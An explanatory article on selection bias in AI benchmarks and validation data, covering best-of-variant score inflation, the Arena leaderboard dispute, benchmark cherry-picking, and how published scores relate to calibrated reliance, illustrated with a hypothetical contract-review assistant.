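# Selection bias in the benchmarks, metrics and validation data behind AI reliability claims

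## What does a claim that an AI system is reliable need from a test score?

Selection bias in AI evaluation is a systematic error in a system's reported performance. It arises when people choose what to test, or which results to publish, in a way that is related to the results. A company that tries ten versions of a model and publishes the score of the luckiest one introduces it. So does a research team that drops the test questions its annotators disagreed on, perhaps for good reasons, if those were also the hard ones. Most claims that an AI system is reliable rest on test scores, and people use these claims to decide when they can act on an answer without checking it.

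Judging AI systems by a shared test goes back to the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded work that made grand promises about translation and object recognition, and it wanted to know whether anything had improved. It set concrete problems, released data for building models, and measured performance on data the builders had not seen. Researchers now use such scores to support much broader claims, which the original method does not guarantee.

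A hypothetical contract-review assistant labels each clause of a contract as either standard or needing a lawyer's attention. Its developer tested it on 500 clauses and advertises only the overall accuracy, 92%. The lawyers who wrote the answer key had marked 400 of those clauses as easy and 100 as hard. The assistant labeled 388 of the easy clauses correctly (97%) and 72 of the hard ones (72%), for a total of 460 out of 500.

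### From a score to an expected error

A reliability claim is a claim that a system gives correct or acceptable results at some rate on some kind of case. "92% accurate" gives the rate but not the kind of case. The 500 clauses are the assistant's validation data, the cases used to establish how well it performs. (Engineers often use the same phrase for the data they use to tune a model, but "tuning data" is clearer.) If the developer published the clauses with a fixed task and a scoring rule so that rival products could compete on them, they would be a benchmark. The scoring rule is the metric, which turns the system's results on the test cases into a number.

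Freiesleben and Zezulka write the number that comes out of a test as the empirical error:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $D_e$ the test data, $x_i$ a clause, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the metric's verdict on a single case, which for plain accuracy is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The assistant made 40 mistakes in 500, so its empirical error is 0.08. What a buyer cares about is closer to the expected error,

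$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

the average over the whole population from which the test cases came, as if the developer could go on testing forever.

The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error when three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough cases.

Independence fails if the test clauses were in the assistant's training data, a problem called contamination. It also fails, less visibly, if the developer adjusted the assistant after seeing its results on those 500 clauses. A little dependence need not ruin the estimate, but it increases the possible error, so the developer needs more cases to compensate.

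Nobody can test directly whether the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this condition as a guideline for collecting data and as a limit on the population the estimate describes. Five hundred clauses from five hundred unrelated contracts come close to meeting it, but the same number from a dozen contracts by one law firm do not, because the firm reuses its wording and the assistant will tend to get the repeats right or wrong together.

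The number of test cases needed depends on the claim. With 500 independent clauses, the standard error of the 92% score is $\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/500}$, or about 1.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 90% to 94%. The interval is wider for the 100 hard clauses, from about 63% to 81%, and those are the clauses a lawyer would most like to know about. Rankings can be even less certain. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 models predicted how teenagers' lives would turn out, resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

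*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were selected. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reliability claim is nearly always about the wider population, because users will ask questions that aren't in the test.

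### What stronger claims need

Even with all three conditions met, the developer has shown only that the assistant gets about 92% right on clauses collected the way these were. A buyer with a filing cabinet of shipping contracts needs more. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I,$$

meaning that measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. They take the idea from psychological testing, where one school of thought treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, and not of the test that produced it. The same 500 clauses might be good evidence that this year's assistant beats last year's, and poor evidence that it can handle shipping contracts.

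In their procedure, an evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The evaluator then repeats these steps with the narrower claim. For the assistant, "92% accurate on contracts" might narrow to "92% accurate on clauses from English-language software licences" on the first pass, and to two separate rates for easy and hard clauses on the second.

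More ambitious inferences from a test score require more conditions. Generalizing from the test cases to the population they are meant to represent requires the three conditions already given. Extrapolating to other relevant tests also requires that performance hold up across related problems and data, and that scores stay informative under other metrics. An inference about the task itself (contract review, for example, rather than labelling clauses) requires arguments that the test problem captures the task, that the data represent its various kinds of case, and that the metric reflects success at it. A decision to use the system requires further conditions about costs and consequences. Following the testing theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

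Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case study is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that was for years the standard measure of progress in computer vision. When researchers tested ImageNet models on similar sets of pictures, absolute scores often fell sharply, while the order of the models stayed much the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore defend the claim of progress only as a claim about rankings. A ranking isn't enough to support a claim of reliability. Knowing that the assistant is the best on the market gives little help to a lawyer deciding whether to read a clause, because she needs to know how often it is wrong.

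*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% of them came with any justification for treating the test as a valid measure of something important. Getting consistent scores doesn't supply that justification, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still systematically leave out part of what it is meant to measure.

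### Selection bias and the four choices behind a score

Let $S$ be a score that a developer might report, and let $T$ equal 1 if the developer reports it and 0 otherwise. Selection bias is the difference between the expected score given that it was reported and the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid T=1]-\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[ST]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}-\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{P(T=1)}$$

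This follows from algebra and holds whatever the reason for the selection. The covariance and the bias are both zero if reporting is unrelated to the score or if the developer reports everything. For a given covariance, the bias is larger when a smaller share of results is reported.

The formula also applies to single cases, with $S$ as the result on one case and $T$ marking whether that case entered the test. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect in tests of whether a model's written-out reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Researchers test this by altering a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Some published analyses count only problems that the model originally answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the model GLM-5.3, that restriction raised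 the result by 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of operations per task, a rough proxy for difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained.

The contract assistant could get its 92% in much the same way. Suppose the developer's archive holds 1,000 clauses, half easy and half hard. Its staff, with no intent to cheat, wrote answers for 400 of the easy ones but only 100 of the hard ones, because hard clauses take a lawyer longer. If the 97% and 72% rates hold across the archive, accuracy is 92% on the 500 test clauses but 84.5% on all 1,000. The covariance is 0.0375 and half the clauses are in the test, so the bias is 0.0375/0.5, or 7.5 points.

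Collecting more clauses in the same lopsided way would not help. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same identity, for a sample of $n$ from a population of $N$, as a product of three terms:

$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N=\rho_{R,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G$$

The correlation $\rho_{R,G}$ between being in the sample and having a high value measures the quality of the data, $f=n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma_G$ is how much the values vary. For the archive, the three terms are about 0.207, 1 and 0.362, and their product is again 0.075. The error depends on the fraction sampled rather than the raw number of cases, so even a tiny correlation badly distorts an estimate for a large population. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between answering surveys and supporting Donald Trump in 2016. With that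 correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. The usual error bars would still narrow as the number of responses grew, but around the wrong number.

Four choices on the way to a published score can let such a correlation in.

The choice of variant means picking one of several versions of a model to release or submit. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes a provider that privately scores several variants and submits the best. This practice led to the dispute over Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard. It inflates the score less when the variants are more alike, and not at all when they are identical.

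The choice of benchmark matters because papers usually report results on only some of the standard datasets. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used a standard statistical model of selective reporting to try to correct a large public table of results for this. Eight of the thirteen fits failed, and the other five gave conflicting estimates of even the direction of the bias. These results leave the size of the bias unknown, so it could still be large.

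The same answers can get different scores under different metrics. ImageNet's contest counted a model as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model would therefore get a perfect score for a photo of a miniature schnauzer if its guesses were "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

Benchmark cases are often chosen because they are easy to get, as with the archive above. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on this kind of convenience sampling.

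### Calibrated reliance

The subject also includes what people do with a score, and the basic vocabulary for this comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People can trust or rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers that would have helped them.

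Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also describe trust by its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its functional specificity, which is how far it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole machine. Calibrated reliance is the corresponding behaviour of following a system where it is likely to be right and not where it is likely to be wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the two failures of calibrated reliance as over-reliance, which is accepting the system's wrong answers, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its right ones.

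A lawyer who believes the advertisement and accepts all 500 labels has, in one sense, perfectly calibrated trust, because she thinks the assistant is right 92% of the time and on these clauses it is. She also accepts 40 wrong labels, 28 of them on hard clauses. If she read just the 100 hard clauses herself, she could catch those 28, which is 70% of the errors for a fifth of the reading. To do that, she needs separate accuracy rates for hard and easy clauses, and she needs to recognise which clauses are hard. Recognising them may be difficult. NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models.

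A model's own calibration is a separate matter, though the shared word invites confusion. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{stated confidence}=p)=p$$

An assistant that attached "92% confident" to all 500 labels would pass this test without helping the lawyer choose what to read. Conversely, people can sensibly rely on an AI even when its confidence is badly calibrated. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes, and confident answers are frequently wrong. But *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned over repeated rounds to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, even when the experimenters had reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Those participants got repeated feedback, whereas a lawyer may not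 learn for years, or ever, that a clause was mislabelled.

All of this assumes that someone can say which answers are correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have taken the idea of calibrated trust from industrial control rooms, where it was reasonable, and applied it to decisions with no settled goal or stable standard of correctness. The objection has some force even for contracts, because whether a liability cap needs a lawyer's attention can depend on how badly the client wants the deal, and the answer key for the 500 clauses didn't account for that. The objection has less force where competent lawyers would agree on the label, and reliability claims are safest when limited to such cases.

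### From score to reliance

Deciding to rely on an AI system based on its published score takes three inferences. The second concerns the deployment population, which is the set of cases the system handles in use, each counted as often as it actually occurs.

| Link | What has to hold | Which choice can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Score → expected performance | Test data independent of the model; cases from one distribution; enough cases | Variant, if the developer kept the version that scored best on this test; cases, if somebody dropped some after seeing the results |
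| Expected performance → performance in use | Test cases resemble the deployment population; the metric counts as right what the user would count as right | Benchmark; metric; cases, if they came from a convenient source |
| Performance in use → decision to rely | The rule for relying reflects the costs of errors and of checking | Metric, if it weighs all errors alike or hides differences between kinds of case |

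The choice of cases appears twice because it can make a score misleading in two ways. If the staff delete thirty clauses that the assistant got wrong, the 92% overstates performance even on the kind of clauses they tested. If they draw a random sample from one software company's archive, the score is a fair estimate for that archive but may be far off for a shipping firm. Adding more cases from the same archive or improving the error bars would not fix this second problem.

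The last link can fail even when the earlier ones are sound. Suppose that reading a clause costs \$20 of a lawyer's time, that an error she misses costs \$200 on average, and that she catches every error in the clauses she reads. If she relies on the 92%, which is accurate, the expected loss from an unread clause is 0.08 × \$200 = \$16. That is less than the cost of reading it, so she reads nothing, and the expected total over 500 clauses is \$8,000. If she uses the separate rates, the expected loss is \$6 on an easy clause and \$56 on a hard one, so she reads only the hard ones, and the expected total falls to \$4,400.

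Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score can justify a decision rule only if the rule weighs costs sensibly, is fair across the groups it affects, and has no bad side effects on the wider system. For example, a law firm might save money by using AI to review easy clauses, but find some years later that its junior lawyers never learned to read them.

Lawyers already work under a standard of this sort. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, quotes the American Bar Association's advice that a lawyer may check a tool's output less closely when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams argues that to apply this standard, a lawyer would have to know how often the tool fails at the task in question, how serious the failures are, and how likely somebody is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI cover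 only how often particular tools fail, at a single moment. Plain accuracy also leaves out the seriousness of failures and the chance of catching them. It counts one error in 500 whether the contract assistant flags a harmless clause or labels a dangerous one as standard. The lawyer loses a few minutes reading the harmless clause, but she may never look at the dangerous one, however carefully she reviews the flagged clauses.

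## How much does reporting the best of many model versions inflate a score?

Developers rarely build just one version of a model. They train it several times with different settings, or adjust it in different ways afterwards, and end up with a handful of variants of roughly the same quality. Suppose the contract assistant's developer tested ten variants on the 500 clauses and advertised the highest score. Even if all ten were equally good, that score would probably overstate how good they are, because the winner is the variant that happened to do best on those particular clauses.

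Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions of drilling rights, where nobody knows how much oil is in the ground and the company that overestimates it most tends to win, and so overpays. When a developer advertises the luckiest of ten scores, its customers bear the loss from the overestimate instead of the developer.

### Luck among equally good variants

Let $k$ variants have the same true accuracy $\mu$. Each one's score has standard error $\sigma$, and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The score of variant $i$ is then

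$$S_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

where $Z_0, Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $Z_0$ is luck that all the variants share, such as an unusually easy batch of clauses, and $Z_i$ is the luck of variant $i$ alone. Shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which variant wins, and it averages out to zero. The variant with the top score is simply the one with the largest $Z_i$, and the expected inflation is

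$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i S_i\big]-\mu=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k,\qquad m_k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\big].$$

The assistant's score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which gives the following inflation:

| Variants tested | $m_k$ | Inflation, independent scores | Inflation, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
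| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |

Most of the damage comes early. Going from one variant to ten adds more than going from ten to a hundred.

With ten independent variants that are all truly 92% accurate, the advertised accuracy would be about 93.9%. A lawyer who believed it would expect 31 errors in 500 clauses and get 40. The effect is larger on a smaller test. If the developer chose the variant by its score on the 100 hard clauses, where the standard error is 4.5 points, the best of ten would look almost 7 points better than it is.

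The correlation $\rho$ between the variants' errors matters as much as the number of variants, and the developer can calculate it from their answers. Two variants with the same accuracy $p$ disagree on a share $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of the clauses. At 92% accuracy, that is about 74 of the 500 clauses if their errors are independent, and about 7 if the correlation is 0.9. Full independence is unrealistic on a shared test, because the gap between the easy and hard clauses would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.14, and variants of one model probably share many more errors than that. If the variants give identical answers, the correlation is 1 and the inflation disappears, as Yang and Chen observed.

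### Luck and quality

Real variants are seldom exactly equal, and then picking the top score also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and write $s=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ for the luck that each variant has to itself. If both are normally distributed, the top score exceeds the variants' average true accuracy by $m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ in expectation, and this splits into two parts:

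$$\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,m_k}_{\text{quality}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,m_k}_{\text{luck}}$$

If the ten assistants' true accuracies average 92% with a standard deviation of one point, and the random errors in their scores are independent, the winner scores about 94.4% on average, but its true accuracy is about 93.0%. The developer is right to sell that variant because it is a point better than a random pick, but the advertised score overstates its accuracy by 1.4 points.

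If a claim is about the variant that customers get, only luck's contribution to the top score's lead over the average is selection bias. As the true differences between variants grow, that lead grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because a clearly better variant would score highest on almost any set of clauses.

### Random seeds and configurations

Outsiders can rarely measure this inflation because developers don't publish their losing versions. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, avoided this problem by deliberately making such selections on 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, and the median table has about 1,900 rows. The measure is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect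 ranking gives 1.

One experiment isolates the effect of luck fairly well. A random forest averages many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data, and a number called the seed determines the samples. Forests that differ only in their seeds are close to equally good. Reporting the best of 10 seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.016, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing however many seeds Roth tried, because its training in this experiment involved no randomness, which corresponds to a correlation of 1 in the formula.

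In another experiment, Roth used 19 model configurations: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five single decision trees. Choosing the best of 10 by their results on the test data gave an AUC 0.040 higher than choosing one at random, and the difference was positive on 92% of the datasets. Roth points out that an inflation of 0.04 can make a medical screening model appear to meet a fixed threshold when it doesn't.

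Roth then cut datasets down to different sizes and repeated both selections:

| Rows | Best of several configurations | Best of 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

The gain from picking seeds almost vanishes in large datasets, as expected if it comes from luck. But it falls by nearly 90% between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, while luck that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would fall by only about a third. The datasets also change at that point, from 239 tables with at least 2,000 rows to 152 with at least 10,000, which may explain much of the drop.

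The gain from picking the best configuration levels off at about 0.04, most likely because much of it reflects real differences in quality. On many tables a forest predicts better than a single tree, and more rows won't change that. Roth compares the winner with a randomly chosen configuration, so the 0.040 includes this real advantage as well as luck. Roth attributes roughly 90% of the selection effect at ordinary dataset sizes to luck, assuming that seeds differ in nothing else. That share looks too high for configurations. If luck made up 90% of a 0.040 gain at 1,900 rows, the gain should have dropped to about 0.02 at 10,000 rows.

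With only one configuration, the baseline should average zero because there is nothing to select, yet Roth measured −0.021. Roth suggests this is noise, but across some 2,000 datasets the figure is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two sides of the comparison must differ in some systematic way. The seed results also depend on the set-up. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the gain from the best of 10 was 0.045, nearly three times the figure for random forests. The direction of these effects is much better established than their exact size.

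### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known dispute over hidden variants concerns the Arena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user of its website types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches:

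$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of model $i$. Excluding ties, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the votes, compared with 57% for a 50-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers, with leaderboard data from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 models identified themselves as Meta's and ten as Google's. The method relies on models naming their makers correctly, and the data came from the run-up to Meta's release of its Llama 4 models, so the counts are a poor guide to how the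 companies compare over a whole year. The paper's conference abstract doesn't name Meta but adds that the provider then made one model public, in second place.

Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models for a live test. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, and two copies of one model would often score that far apart.

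Reporting the best of several identical models can inflate a score on Arena, because each copy gets its own prompts, opponents and voters, and their luck is therefore largely independent. It produces no inflation on a fixed test, where identical models give the same answers to the same questions.

The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably includes some real difference in how much voters liked the answers, but two results aren't enough to estimate how much of the gap is real.

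Singh and colleagues prove that the expected best of several independent scores is higher than the expected score of any one of them, provided the scores vary at all. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score is at most $x$, the probability that all $N$ scores are at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller whenever $F(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't show how large the increase is, so they estimated it by simulation, but their revised paper reports the result inconsistently. The body gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box still gives about 100 points from testing 10.

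They made five recommendations to Arena:

- Publish the score of every variant submitted, permanently, with no option to withdraw it.
- Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider.
- Retire models at the same rate whether they are proprietary, open-weight or open-source.
- Give more votes to the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain.
- List every model removed from the leaderboard. The team counted 205 that Arena had all but stopped showing to users, against 47 on its official list.

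### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of this. It called the 100-point claim the product of a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping intervals, which the original paper had omitted. (The revised paper includes them.)

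On fairness, Arena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said that large companies test more because they build more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also objected that the paper left out open-weight models when it put the open share of the leaderboard at 8.8%. Arena put the share at 40.9%. The open categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

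Arena is right about how much luck inflates a score. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points, according to Singh and colleagues' appendix. Multiplying by $m_{50}$ gives about 14 points for the best of 50 identical variants, close to Arena's 11. The appendix's figure is 17.7 because it replaces $m_k$ with the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which is too high at $k = 50$.

The appendix also considers variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and reports a "bias" of about 56 points for the best of 50. With the exact value of $m_{50}$, the gain is about 47 points, of which 43 come from quality and only 4 from luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note giving Arena's side, makes the same objection to the original simulation, which mixed real differences between models with chance in the votes.

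Arena's claim that the bias quickly goes to zero is too optimistic. New votes are free of selection bias, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones only dilute the inflation from luck. A variant that won on 3,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more keeps about 60% of that inflation, so 11 points become 6 or 7. The full inflation is still present on launch day, when a new model's rank gets the most attention.

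The argument that choosing a better model isn't bias holds for claims about that model if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta's public Llama 4 was not the version listed on Arena, so a user who chose it for its rank was relying on another model's score. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena described the listed version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making that clearer.

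The argument also fails when people use the leaderboard to judge which company builds better models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families ended up ahead because its developer picked the best of several variants, while the stronger family entered only one. The winning score may be accurate for that variant and still be misleading about which family is better.

Arena measures quality by what its voters prefer, and a developer can train a model to match those preferences. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the result can't be read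 as a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions. That is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without improving on a test of general knowledge. None of these scores measures how often a model would answer a lawyer's questions correctly.

The critics have the stronger argument about disclosure. Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that this doesn't address cherry-picking, because the company has already seen its other variants' scores by the time it releases one. He asked for a footnote on each top-ranked model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. With that information, a reader could use the formula to estimate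 how much of a score is due to luck, or a statistician could estimate it by resampling the votes. Without the number of variants, outsiders can only calculate how the ranking would change under different guesses about that number.

### Arena's policy now

Arena changed its rules soon after the dispute. In its May 2025 policy, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, it added a "preliminary" tag for every model tested anonymously and then released, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) directly addressed the Llama 4 problem by requiring a company that wanted an early listing for a model to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model.

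The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. The "preliminary" tag applies regardless of how many variants a company tested, unlike the "provisional" mark of May 2025. Arena removes the tag after "enough" fresh votes but doesn't say how many that is. It keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues wanted. It still lets companies test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", sets no numerical limit, and shares the results with them privately. A company can withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but not one that is already public.

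The policy also requires only 1,000 votes for a stable rating, though Arena says it typically collects more. The inflation from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Arena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 versions would rise to about 19 with only 1,000 votes.

Arena could simply drop the votes that a company used to choose its winner and score the released model only on later ones. This would remove the luck from the score while letting companies test as many variants as they like. Arena is able to do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though the changelog gives no reason. Its current policy doesn't require the same for models chosen from private variants, or require anyone to publish how many variants there were.

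## Can the choice of benchmarks decide which system looks best?

Even a developer who reports true scores for the exact model it sells has to decide which tests to report. Suppose three companies sell contract-review assistants, and there are four public benchmarks, each built from one kind of contract. These invented figures give each assistant's accuracy in percent:

| Assistant | Software licences | Leases | Employment | Shipping | Average of all four |
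|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 93 | 82 | 78 | 87 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 91 | 87 | 89 |
| C | 84 | 87 | 87 | 94 | 88 |

B has the best average across all four benchmarks. But if A's maker reports only licences and leases, A comes first with an average of 94%, and it stays first if the maker adds either of the other two benchmarks. C comes first if its maker reports shipping and any one other benchmark. There are fifteen ways to choose at least one benchmark from the four, and each assistant comes first in five of them.

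The results in this table differ across benchmarks because the assistants are good at different things, not because of luck. A longer test reduces the inflation that comes from testing many variants, but even a million clauses per benchmark would not change this table. All three companies could publish true numbers with narrow error bars and still each claim to have the most accurate assistant.

Reporting a single benchmark is fine if the claim is equally narrow. A shipping firm should buy C, and C's maker can advertise 94% on shipping contracts without misleading anyone. Reporting becomes misleading when a company uses a few chosen benchmarks to support a claim about contracts in general.

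### Cherry-picking, convenience and habit

The best-known demonstration of deliberate cherry-picking comes from the UCR archive, a collection of labelled time series such as heartbeats and leaf outlines. Researchers have used it since 2002 to compare classification methods, and many report results on only some of its datasets. From about 2006 to 2011, the curators gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on every dataset, but some still tested on only a few.

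*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what this can hide with a mock results section, based on real experiments, for a method called FQT. On all 20 datasets in that section, FQT had a lower error rate than a standard method, by 2.7 percentage points on average. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 20 wins out of 20 would be about one in a million.

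FQT ("First Quarter Truncation") discards the first 25% of every time series and then applies the standard method unchanged. Across all 85 datasets then available, it cut the error rate by at least one point on 19 and matched or did worse than the standard method on the other 66. On one dataset, the error rate rose by 23 points. The mock paper used 20 datasets, which were the 19 wins and one near miss.

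Dau and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating for using a subset of the datasets. Many people choose datasets for convenience, because they are short of time or their method is slow. They reject lack of space as an excuse, since one scatter plot can show any number of datasets, but they praise a team that openly chose 17 datasets with few cases because its algorithm was slow. Even a choice made for an honest reason can bias the result. If a slow method happens to do best on small datasets, choosing them to save time raises its score as much as choosing them for the score would.

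A whole field can also settle on the same few tests. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) call this community bias in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They give the example of GLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Every highly cited paper they checked on improving pretrained language models reported GLUE results, and reviewers had come to expect them. Seven of the eight tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate, which suits the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Such a suite can favour one family of models even if no author cheats.

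In fields without an agreed benchmark suite, such as recommender systems, researchers have more freedom to choose tests that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery". A shared suite denies individual authors this freedom, but any bias in the suite then affects everyone's results.

### How many systems can come first

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how high a forecasting method could rank if someone chose the datasets to favor it. They compared 13 methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on 13 standard datasets (the paper's own list has 14) covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic. For every subset of datasets of a given size, they ranked the methods by forecasting error, then found the best rank each method reached on any subset.

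With four datasets, reportedly a typical number for the field, 46% of the methods (six of 13) could come first and 77% (ten of 13) could finish in the top three, depending on which datasets were chosen. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

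These figures show what selection makes possible, but not how often researchers do it. A method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first on just one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets drawn from the 13. Some methods also have much more to gain from selection than others. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and careful selection could put it first across as many as six datasets combined. The classical method ETS varied less and tied for the best median rank.

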